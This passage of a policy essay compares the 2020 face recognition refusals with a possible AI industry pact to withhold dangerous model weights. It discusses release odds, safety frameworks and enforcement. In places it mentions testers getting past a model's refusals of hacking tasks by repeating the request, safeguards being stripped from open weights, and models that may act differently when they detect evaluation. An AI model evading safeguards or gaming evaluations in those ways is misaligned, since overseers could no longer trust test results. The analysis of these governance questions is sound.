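| Portland, Oregon | 2020 | No use by city agencies, or by businesses in places open to the public | – |
| Vermont | 2020 | No police use until the legislature allows it | Exception for child sexual exploitation cases, 2021 |
| New Orleans | 2020 | No police use | Allowed for violent crimes, 2022 |
| Massachusetts | 2020 | Police generally need a court order | – |
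| Minneapolis | 2021 | No use by city agencies, including police | – |
| Virginia | 2021 | No local police use without a state law allowing it | Allowed under conditions, 2022 |
| Maine | 2021 | No government use, with exceptions such as serious crimes | – |
| Colorado | 2022 | Public reports, human review, warrants for continuing surveillance | – |
| Montana | 2023 | Warrant for most police searches | – |
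| Maryland | 2024 | Police searches only for listed serious crimes | – |

Several limits on police use of face recognition were soon loosened or allowed to expire. Virginia's near-ban lasted a year before the legislature let police use software that had scored at least 98% accuracy in NIST's tests. New Orleans reversed its policy after about a year and a half, when murders had risen sharply and the mayor and police wanted to use the technology again. California let its three-year ban on face recognition in police body cameras expire at the end of 2022. Public anger about policing had helped these limits pass, but political support weakened when crime became the more urgent worry.

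Some police also worked around the rules that remained. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run searches that their own cities did not allow. A year later it reported that New Orleans police had been getting live alerts from a private network of face recognition cameras, although the city's 2022 rules did not permit this. Police can easily evade a ban on one agency if a neighbouring agency has the software, and they could likewise get around one vendor's refusal by buying from another.

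The laws that have lasted mostly regulate face recognition searches instead of banning them. Detroit accepted a similar limit in 2024, when it settled a lawsuit brought by Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested. The city agreed that officers would no longer arrest anyone based on a face recognition match alone.

In New York, where the debate continues, a coalition is pushing for bills that would ban police, landlords and schools from using face recognition, according to Ban the Scan's *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*. In May 2026 Erie County, which includes Buffalo, banned businesses, but not police, from using it after a disclosure about the supermarket chain Wegmans (Maung, 2026, *Erie County, New York, bans businesses from using facial recognition*).

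### Waiting for a law that does not come

Microsoft's condition has kept its pledge in place for more than six years, far longer than the year Amazon first offered, though Microsoft had no police customers to lose. The condition was also meant to encourage Congress to act, and Congress has not done so.

A refusal puts pressure on lawmakers only if someone misses the product. Police chiefs had little reason to ask Congress for a law that would bring Microsoft back, because they could buy from NEC, Idemia or Clearview. In Colorado, by contrast, LexisNexis's refusal in July 2020 took away a tool that police used regularly, and the state passed its law two years later. Other states passed similar laws without losing a supplier, so the refusal may not have caused Colorado's. Still, it is the only known case in which a vendor made supply conditional on a law and a legislature met the condition.

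The people who most want face recognition restricted may be better off with no federal law than with the one Microsoft prefers. While Congress does nothing, Microsoft's software stays out of local police departments and city bans survive. A permissive federal law would bring Microsoft back into the market and might also weaken some local rules. The deadlock also lets other vendors keep selling without national limits, but it gives campaigners a reason to hold out for a ban.

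Passing the Moratorium Act, as the campaigners wanted, could also release Microsoft from its promise not to sell face recognition to local police, because the Act would probably meet the condition of a national law grounded in human rights. A city that gave up its federal grants could then lawfully buy face recognition from Microsoft for the first time since 2020, though Microsoft would be unlikely to start selling at such a moment.

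In practice the pledges last as long as the companies want them to. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, so secretly resuming police sales would carry some legal risk, although vague promises are hard to enforce. A company that announced it was resuming sales would face mainly bad publicity.

Amazon had to make a public decision in May 2021 because its original pledge lasted only one year, a limit that had looked like the pledge's weakest part. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft has had a deadline since.

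## Where refusing a police sale differs from withholding model weights

In June 2020 Amazon could cut off a sheriff's face searches because Rekognition ran on Amazon's own servers. On 1 December 2026 Amazon published the weights of Ergo, a large language model, for anyone to download, and it cannot recall those copies. AI developers who agreed to withhold dangerous models would be trying to prevent releases like that. Withholding weights differs from refusing a police customer in several ways, most of which make it harder for a few companies to succeed on their own.

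### Hosted access and open release

A model's weights are numbers, which can run into the trillions, that a computer adjusts during training until the model performs well. Afterwards the weights are ordinary files, and copying them costs very little.

A developer can let other people use its model through hosted access, where it keeps the weights on its own servers and customers send requests over the internet, or through an open release, where it publishes the weights so that anyone can run the model on their own machines. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) distinguishes open weights from open source, where the developer also publishes the training data and code, but a person who wants to misuse a model needs only the weights.

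A developer that hosts its model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards when somebody gets around them, and withdraw the model altogether. It permanently loses these abilities when it releases the weights openly, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models for the British government. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily. AISI's testers didn't need to undo it in DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which refused hacking tasks only occasionally. When it did refuse, they repeated the request a few times until it complied.

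In late October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its apps and hosted service and promised to publish the weights by 4 November, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Until it published the weights on 4 November, Moonshot could still have decided to withhold them.

Withholding weights also costs a company less than refusing a customer. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft promised to turn police away, while an AI developer that withholds weights can still charge the same people for hosted access. That should make the policy easier to maintain, but it also makes the policy less protective, because a criminal can misuse a hosted model until the developer notices.

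Open releases also have benefits. AISI mentions that users can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own work, and rely on it without worrying that the supplier will change or discontinue it. Some safety research also requires access to the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the example of a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model and published everything. A pact against all open releases would give up these benefits even for harmless models.

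### The two refusals compared

| | Refusing to sell face recognition to police | Withholding a model's weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping supply later | Easy for a hosted service, harder for software the customer has installed | Impossible once people have downloaded the weights |
| How supply grows | Agency by agency | One release can supply everyone |
| Who the users are | Mostly known to the seller | Mostly unknown |
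| Who can build the product | About 100 developers in 2019 | Far fewer, because training costs much more |
| What the company gives up | The customer | The benefits of an open release, but not hosted sales |

The second row matters most. Suppose that ten vendors each supply a tenth of the police forces that use face recognition, and three stop. If their customers can't switch, 30% of those forces lose the technology. Now suppose that three of ten AI developers withhold their weights and a fourth publishes the weights of an equally good model. Anyone who wanted such a model can have it, and the three have prevented only the use of their own versions. The replacement rate, meaning the share of withdrawn supply that others replace, can rise gradually as police forces find new vendors, but for weights it jumps to nearly 1 on the day of the first comparable release.

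Police vendors don't always know their users either. Some sell through integrators, and officers signed up for Clearview without telling their superiors. But a vendor can at least ask for a badge number. Developers of open models mostly have download counts, such as those in NIST's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model. In its first month, people downloaded it from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, only a tenth as often as they had downloaded DeepSeek R1. Such counts roughly indicate popularity, but they don't identify anyone, and one download can be copied any number of times. A developer can forbid certain uses in its licence, but it can't see who breaks the rules. It also can't publish weights for everyone except criminals, the way Microsoft could refuse American police departments and keep its other customers.

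Training a leading AI model costs far more than training a face recognition model, which works in favour of withholding. A company that trains a large face-matching network on 10 million photographs, going through the set 20 times at 70 billion calculations per photograph, performs about 1.4 × 10^19 calculations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10^24 to train Kimi K2.5, or roughly 400,000 times as many. The face-matching figures are only plausible assumptions, but even if their total were a thousand times too low, Kimi K2.5 would still have taken about 400 times as many calculations. Many small firms could therefore replace IBM, while few companies can replace a leading AI developer.

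That barrier gets lower with time. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10^25 calculations, though it calls the figure speculative. Kimi K2.5, released less than six months after GPT-5 and trained with perhaps a tenth of the computing power, scored 148 on Epoch AI's general index, against 150 for GPT-5. People who download a model don't have to pay for its training, but they need machines that can run it, and the largest models are too big for a home computer. However, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of leading models within a year.

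### The chance that somebody releases

If a single release is enough to supply everyone, the main thing to estimate is the chance that at least one developer makes one. Call the number of developers capable of building the model *n*, and the probability that each one publishes its weights p1, p2 and so on up to pn. Then:

chance of at least one release = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)...(1 − pn)

Each bracket is the chance that one developer withholds its weights. Multiplying the brackets gives the chance that all of them do, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that at least one does not.

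If each of ten developers has an independent 10% chance of releasing its weights, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If three of them join the pact and are certain to withhold, the chance falls by only 13 percentage points, to 1 − 0.9^7, or about 52%. Eight would have to join to bring it below 20%.

The 10% is invented, but ten is a reasonable number of developers for an example. Lambert's timeline of important open releases since January 2025 includes six companies, five of them Chinese. Adding Amazon and the French company Mistral makes eight, though not all of them are close to the frontier.

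The example probably overstates the pact's effect, because it gives all ten developers the same chance of releasing. The companies most willing to sign are likely to be those least likely to release anyway. If each of the three signatories had a 1% chance of releasing without the pact, and each of the other seven had a 10% chance, the pact would reduce the chance of at least one release from about 54% to 52%.

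The formula also assumes that the developers decide independently. June 2020 gives good reason to doubt this, because each refusal probably encouraged the next. If three AI developers publicly withheld a model, and this embarrassed the other seven enough to halve each one's chance of releasing it from 10% to 5%, the chance that at least one would release it would fall to about 30%.

A pact can also make outsiders more likely to publish, because an outsider that releases its weights gets more attention and faces less competition when well-known companies withhold theirs. If that raised the chance of publishing for each of the seven outsiders from 10% to 15%, the chance that at least one would publish would be about 68%, slightly higher than with no pact. The specialised vendors in 2020 showed no sign of following IBM, so there is no reason to expect that outsiders will always copy restraint.

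The developers' choices would also not be independent if they had a shared cause, such as an alarming test result that led all ten to hold back. If the ten always made the same choice, the chance of a release would be 10%, the same as for any one of them, rather than 65%. A pact among three then adds almost nothing if the others would have held back anyway, but evidence that persuades all ten is very valuable.

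### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, argue that there would be too many risky releases even if every developer cared only about the common good.

In their model, several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each estimates, with some random error, whether it would do more good than harm. If the action is harmful, most people will probably judge it correctly, but one overly optimistic person is enough for it to be taken. The larger the group, the more likely it is to include such a person. One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits in 1859. Many other people could have done so but had not, and the rabbits ruined large areas of farmland.

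The chance that at least one developer makes a mistake has the same form as the release formula, with the chance of a mistake in place of the chance of a release. If publishing a model would do harm equal to one standard deviation of the error in judging it, each developer has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the release a good idea. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50% with four developers and about 82% with ten.

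The unilateralist's curse is named after the winner's curse in auctions. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner may well have paid too much, since nobody else thought the item was worth that price. A sensible bidder allows for this and bids less. Bostrom and colleagues recommend a similar adjustment, which they call the principle of conformity. They say people who could act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel out the bias.

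The paper suggests several ways to do this. The developers could share their evidence, or hold a majority vote and accept the result. A developer that can't consult the others could demand a larger expected benefit before acting. In one worked example, each person's estimate of the benefit has a typical error of 1. If there are two people, each should act only if they put the benefit above 0.54, and if there are four, the threshold rises to 1. The paper's real example of group restraint is the American microbiologists who agreed in 1974 to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The pause held until attendees at a conference in February 1975 agreed on safety guidelines.

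One objection is that mavericks have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought this was wrong. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history might not have gone better if people had always followed their principle of conformity, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds its criticism on that admission. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies were so hostile to dissent that a bias towards acting alone did some good. These replies are reasonable but hard to test. The objection is more persuasive against conformity as a general rule than against withholding a model that could help thousands of strangers attack computer systems, because one mistaken release might outweigh many good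 ones.

The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful for AI. Developers read the same research and run similar tests, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. That makes a lone misjudgement less common than the model predicts. A vote would also offer less protection, because most developers could be wrong for the same reason.

A more practical difficulty is that AI companies would have a financial stake in the vote. Companies that sell hosted access would benefit if a vote stopped a rival from giving away a similar model, and an antitrust plaintiff would point this out. A developer that hoped to win customers with an open release would have the opposite bias. Bostrom and colleagues also consider a country that wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. They think the others might fairly exclude it, but excluding a determined developer would not stop it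 from publishing.

Conformity can also go too far. If every member of a group had to approve a release, the most pessimistic member would decide for everyone, and one company's mistake would keep useful models private. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse.

### Suppliers outside the pact

If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had agreed at the start of autumn 2026 to withhold the weights of their most capable models, they would mostly have been promising to continue as before. OpenAI had published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, but that model scored 141 on Epoch AI's index, while GPT-5, which OpenAI launched two days later without releasing its weights, scored 150.

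Other companies kept releasing weights. Mistral released the trillion weights of its Large 4 model in late October, as The Next Web reported. Moonshot followed with Kimi K3.1 Pro in November and Amazon with Ergo in December. These releases came from France, China and the United States, so even a binding rule in one of those countries would have left the other two companies free to publish.

Alibaba, on the other hand, launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, without releasing its weights, Bloomberg reported in November. Alibaba has published many smaller models, but it also kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025. It did not need a pact to do this. Selling hosted access to its best model was probably reason enough, and the company could change its policy whenever that stopped being profitable.

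Moonshot went ahead with its release but first tried to make the model less dangerous. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises the company's account, in which the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced the skill to security material in two stages of training, removed that material from both, and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

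Moonshot measured the effect by comparing the released model with a version trained on the uncut data. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts at each task to run arbitrary code on the target. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives the scores for two other open-weight models.

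| Model | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts (unreleased) | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model was still far better at hacking than the one it replaced, and an attacker could have used DeepSeek's model instead. Among the models tested, Moonshot's cuts lowered the best open-weight score from 90.5% to 85.7%, so DeepSeek's model made up for about half of what Moonshot removed. Someone with the weights and suitable training data could also try to teach the model some of the missing skills.

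Still, Moonshot showed this restraint without having made any promise to its American competitors. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that the announcement came amid growing fears about AI-powered hacking. Moonshot said it aimed to keep open weights from pushing forward the most advanced hacking abilities, and that the model remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Under this rule, Moonshot's restraint depends on what American companies do. If they release more dangerous hosted models, Moonshot can publish more dangerous weights.

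### How much time withholding buys

The pact can still reduce harm if it only delays an outsider's release of a dangerous model. If the model becomes freely available in June instead of January, it does less harm as long as people use those months to prepare. The delay is roughly the lag between the leading closed models and comparable open ones.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by taking an open model's score on a general index of ability and finding how much earlier a publicly available closed model had first matched it. Kimi K3.1 Pro equalled Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had launched 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights at launch, everyone would have had that level of ability about two months sooner.

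Other estimates of the gap between open and closed models use different tests. Epoch AI averaged the gap on its own index over the first months of 2026, and Mozilla compared the length of tasks each kind of model could complete. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) used 17 benchmarks and separated those with public questions from those with private ones. AISI and Epoch AI have also measured hacking ability separately, and Barry reports Epoch AI's result in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

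| What the test measured | How far open models trailed |
| --- | --- |
| General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 64 days |
| General ability, Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | 175 days |
| General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of tasks completed, September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| Hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
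| Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Open models are roughly two to six months behind closed ones in general ability and four to seven months behind in hacking. The true lag could well be longer, because open models do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because developers can train for questions they have seen. Raschka also notes that companies may reach a given score internally well before they launch a model. AISI found that the gap in hacking was six to ten months in 2025 and had since narrowed. Epoch AI's later result doesn't suggest that it has kept shrinking, but the two groups used different tests.

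Most of this lag exists because companies already choose to withhold weights, so a pact would add less than the full lag. Raschka's figures for 3 December give a rough estimate of the delay that additional members could add. Kimi K3.1 Pro was then 93 days behind, and Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. If no Chinese company had published any weights, the lag would have been up to 84 days longer. The difference would be smaller if Mistral's Large 4 scores higher than Ergo. The release formula gives a larger increase of about five months. If each of ten developers has a constant 10% chance of releasing in any year, the average wait for the first release is about 11 months. If three of them agree not to release, the average wait is about 16 months.

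Withholding weights can't protect the lead completely while hosted access continues. The Decoder reported American allegations that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on answers from a closed model. This technique, known as distillation, requires only hosted access. If distillation explains much of how outsiders catch up, developers would also have to control their hosted services more tightly.

AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have a similar model without safeguards. How much this helps depends on how quickly repairs reach the public. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A few months is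 enough time to write and distribute many such fixes, but not to pass most laws. Colorado's face recognition law, for example, came about two years after LexisNexis's refusal.

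## What a joint agreement on weights would have to contain

Critics found gaps in the 2020 pledges by IBM, Amazon and Microsoft within days. AI developers who wanted to jointly withhold dangerous weights would need to draft their agreement more carefully. They could start from the safety policies most of the big developers already publish.

### What developers have already promised

Frontier AI safety policies describe levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards a developer will apply at each. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a research group that tests AI models, counts twelve such policies, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Each company wrote its own, and none of these four policies is a promise to a competitor.

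Google is the most explicit about weights. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends how well developers should guard the weights of dangerous models, using a 1-to-5 scale from the research institute RAND that rates security by how capable a thief it can stop. A model that gives serious help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack should get slightly more than level 2. One that could do all the work of any Google team improving AI should get level 4, though Google adds that the whole field would have to do the same.

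Google also allows itself to accept weaker security if this at least matches what other companies apply to similar models, and to publish the weights of a dangerous model if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. If a rival published comparable weights, almost any level of security at Google would match the rival's, because the rival would be protecting nothing. Similarly, for hosted models, Google counts the weak safeguards of a comparable public model as a sign that its own release adds little risk. The Substack analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* objects that all this relies on Google's internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

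OpenAI has a narrower version of the same escape clause. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous ability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, it also needs safeguards during development. An April 2025 revision added that "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this line, but OpenAI had said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

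The framework is due for revision. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced a broader approach in August 2026, after the company had paused some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI still used the existing thresholds in September, when it designated Astra as its first model at the Critical level for hacking, according to its *Path to Astra*.

Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. The version it adopted in February 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), recommends safeguards for the whole industry but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Brad Smith made a very similar argument about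 a race to the bottom in face recognition. The policy deals with weights mainly as something to protect from theft, and it recommends security at roughly RAND's level 4 for the most dangerous models.

Meta's policy matters because Meta has published the weights of many of its models. In its original Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, Meta promised not to release a model that would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe, unless Meta could reduce the risk. It also promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. The word "uniquely" could work like a rival clause, because a model no longer uniquely enables a catastrophe once someone else has published an equally capable model.

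No joint commitment to withhold weights is publicly known. The closest is an agreement among the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement allows a member to warn the others if it finds that its model can help with a weapon, but does not stop it from publishing the weights.

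Companies have recently been discussing limits on training instead. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,171 employees of AI companies, warned that the world lacks the tools to slow progress deliberately. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that in September Sam Altman talked to OpenAI's staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. By October he was presenting them with three proposals the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would struggle to get every leading developer to agree.

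On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards that would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called this "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is harsh on a first proposal, but it is only a proposal, and it concerns how capable models become, whereas a pact on weights would govern who gets a copy.

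### Who signs, and what triggers the promise

A pact on weights would need to specify precisely which developers it covers, whereas Amazon's pledge was vague about which buyers it excluded. The pact could bind each signatory, its subsidiaries and any company that receives its weights under licence, and let any other developer join on the same terms. Open membership would also make the pact look less like a way to shut out competitors, though it would not remove the antitrust risk.

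The main difficulty is still that the companies most willing to sign are those least likely to publish their weights even without an agreement. Signatures from five closed developers could look impressive but reduce risk less than one from Moonshot, which publishes its weights.

The signatories would then have to agree on when a model is too dangerous to publish. People who download weights can strip out the safeguards, so testing only the model as shipped is not enough. A better trigger is whether skilled testers can alter a copy so that it passes an agreed test of hacking or weapons work. OpenAI ran a similar test before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. It trained a copy to be as harmful as possible in biology and hacking, and judged that even this copy fell short of its High threshold.

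A test that means the same thing at every company is hard to find. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested common limits on training based on "perplexity and other measurements". Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Companies usually average the error over tokens, which are words and fragments of words. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes Anthropic's average look better.

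Suppose two equally good models each make a total error of 12 units in predicting the same sentence. If the first splits the sentence into 10 tokens and the second into 15, their average errors per token are 1.2 and 0.8. If the limit were 1.0, only the second model would have crossed it.

The companies could fix this problem by dividing the error by the number of letters, which is the same for both. But perplexity would still be a poor trigger for withholding weights, because it measures general ability, and two models with similar general ability can differ in how dangerous they are, as Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro showed. Perplexity might be more useful as an early warning. Pachocki expects new capabilities to appear within a certain range of scores, but admits he does not know what they will be or whether anyone is testing for them, so a pact that named only today's dangers could miss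 them.

### What counts as a release

The agreement could define release as any transfer after which the developer can no longer shut the copy down. This covers publishing the weights and selling them to a customer who runs the model on its own machines, as Detroit did with its face recognition software. A developer could still rent another company's servers if it kept control of the weights. It could also sell access through a reseller that only passes requests to the developer's servers, because the reseller never holds a copy.

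Theft would need a separate rule, because if every leak counted as a breach, a company that had been robbed would have a reason to hide it. The agreement could require each signatory to secure its weights to an agreed RAND security level and report any theft within days, and treat a leak as a breach only if the company had failed to meet that level or to report in time. RAND's levels describe the attacker that security should stop, so two companies could still disagree about whether a particular data centre had reached level 3.

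A developer could also get around the pact by training a smaller model on the withheld model's answers and publishing that. Banning all such models would be excessive, since many are harmless. Running the same danger test on every model a signatory wants to publish, however it was trained, would be simpler.

A pact on weights would not stop outsiders from copying the most capable models by training on their answers, because those models would still be sold as hosted services. OpenAI's *Security* news page lists a report of 30 September 2026 about disrupting "a coordinated model-distillation campaign". In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that slowing American development would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to copy or steal from. Signatories could agree to watch for customers who collect answers in bulk,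 but they could not take back answers already sold.

### Who checks, and when it ends

A breach would be much easier to spot than in 2020, because publishing weights is a public act, whereas Amazon could have sold face recognition to a police force unnoticed. But outsiders couldn't see whether a signatory had tested a model honestly before deciding that it was safe to publish.

The companies should not make that decision alone. At OpenAI, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice, with a board committee overseeing them. Anthropic's policy goes further and provides for outside reviewers, who see almost all of its risk reports and may publish their disagreements. A pact could have a public body such as Britain's AI Security Institute test each model before release and publish whether it passed. Each signatory could also publish a regular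 compliance statement, as the Safe Face Pledge required. The tester would have to keep each company's detailed results from the others, to protect trade secrets and avoid giving an antitrust plaintiff more evidence.

Even an honest outside tester could be wrong. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising when someone is evaluating them, and a model that behaves differently during a test could pass when it should fail. The tester can publish a correction, but people will already have downloaded the weights.

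The pact also needs terms for ending. The signatories could follow Amazon's original one-year pause by setting a fixed date on which the pact would expire unless they publicly renewed it. Between renewals, the promise could lapse for a single model if the outside tester confirmed that someone else had already published equally dangerous weights.

"Equally dangerous" would have to mean no more dangerous than the published model. If a signatory could publish a slightly more dangerous one, the next could go slightly further, and these small steps would eventually undo the pact. The larger problem is that signatories would benefit if an outsider published first, because they could then publish too. They might therefore put little effort into persuading outsiders to hold back.

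### Promises that depend on rivals

A developer that doesn't want to hold back alone can make a conditional commitment, which binds it only while others do the same. None of the June 2020 pledges worked this way. Anthropic's policy contains three such commitments, two of which can delay a model. Both apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a reasonable cost or that help double the pace of AI progress.

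If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It will also match its competitors' safety if it has strong evidence that *all* competitors that have such a model, or soon will, can make that argument. Neither commitment applies if one competitor is close behind with weak safeguards, which is when a promise would be most useful. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it does not promise to.

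Under a less strict condition, developers could still withhold weights if some rivals refused. Suppose each of five developers withholds the weights of its next dangerous model only if at least three of the other four are withholding theirs.

| Developers withholding | What each of them does | What each of the others does | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | Sees 0 withholding, publishes | Stays at 0 |
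| 1 | Sees 0 others, gives up | Sees 1 withholding, publishes | Falls to 0 |
| 2 | Sees 1 other, gives up | Sees 2 withholding, publishes | Falls to 0 |
| 3 | Sees 2 others, gives up | Sees 3 withholding, joins | Falls to 0 or rises to 5, depending on who moves first |
| 4 | Sees 3 others, continues | Sees 4 withholding, joins | Rises to 5 |
| 5 | Sees 4 others, continues | – | Stays at 5 |

Two outcomes are stable, one in which all five companies withhold their weights and one in which none does. The same companies with the same promises could end up in either. If they all start out publishing, no company has a reason to stop first. They could solve this by signing an agreement that, like many treaties, binds nobody until enough parties have signed, in this case four, so that the first to sign would not have to withhold alone.

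Suppose that one of the five refuses to withhold its weights, regardless of what the others do. The remaining four each see three others withholding, so they continue. If a second developer refuses, the remaining three each see only two others withholding, so they stop withholding too.

A pact that survives one refusal may still protect nobody, since one release is enough to supply everyone. That release could come from a sixth company that never joined, even if the five members kept their promises. If a clause ended the pact whenever an outsider published a comparable model, the sixth company could end the whole arrangement by itself. It would be better for such a clause to lift the restriction only on the model concerned.

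A looser condition makes a pact more likely to last but less likely to work. If each of a developer's four rivals has an independent 90% chance of withholding, the condition that all four withhold has a 0.9^4, or about 66%, chance of being met. The condition that at least three withhold has a 0.9^4 + 4 × 0.9^3 × 0.1, or about 95%, chance. The difference of about 29 percentage points comes entirely from cases in which one rival publishes.

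Conditional commitments also carry more legal risk than the pledges of 2020. If competitors sign a text that makes each promise depend on the others, a plaintiff hardly needs to infer an agreement, and the September 2026 lawsuit already challenges looser cooperation. Anthropic published its conditions on its own, which is safer but gives it no assurance about what anyone else will do. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action by developers and government measures to help them coordinate. An explicit legal exemption would make a conditional pact much easier to sign.

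### When a government retaliates

The companies that refused to sell face recognition to police in 2020 are not known to have lost any federal contracts as a result, although a former intelligence chief wanted Microsoft to lose them. In 2026, by contrast, Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government would not accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). A company with this label can lose business with defence contractors as well as with the Pentagon.

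The dispute was about how the military could use Claude, not about weights. Anthropic was also not refusing to sell, since it was willing to keep supplying the Pentagon within the limits Anthropic had set.

The courts have disagreed about the government's response. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

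Rival suppliers made deals with the Pentagon before the courts ruled. Elon Musk's xAI had already agreed to let the military use its model for any lawful purpose. On 27 February, hours after the government moved to cut Anthropic off, Altman announced that OpenAI would supply the Pentagon's classified networks. He said the contract reflected OpenAI's principles against mass domestic surveillance and for human responsibility over the use of force. If so, OpenAI may have obtained some of what Anthropic had asked for. But the Pentagon had shown that it could find another supplier within a day, even if moving its work to that supplier took much longer.

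An agreement to withhold weights might not provoke the same reaction, since the American government has its own reasons to keep a model that helps with cyberattacks away from foreign rivals. But the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models, and officials might resent a group of companies deciding which models Americans may have.

The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A developer that withholds weights keeps that ability, so a military customer may insist on a copy it can run by itself. Handing one over would break the pact under the definition of release above. The signatories could allow it on condition that the military guarded the copy closely and never passed it on, but the developer would then have no technical means of enforcing limits like the ones Anthropic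 wanted.

If all the leading developers refused to hand over a copy of their weights, the government could not simply turn to a competitor, as it did in February. It could still punish them all, because it also enforces antitrust law.
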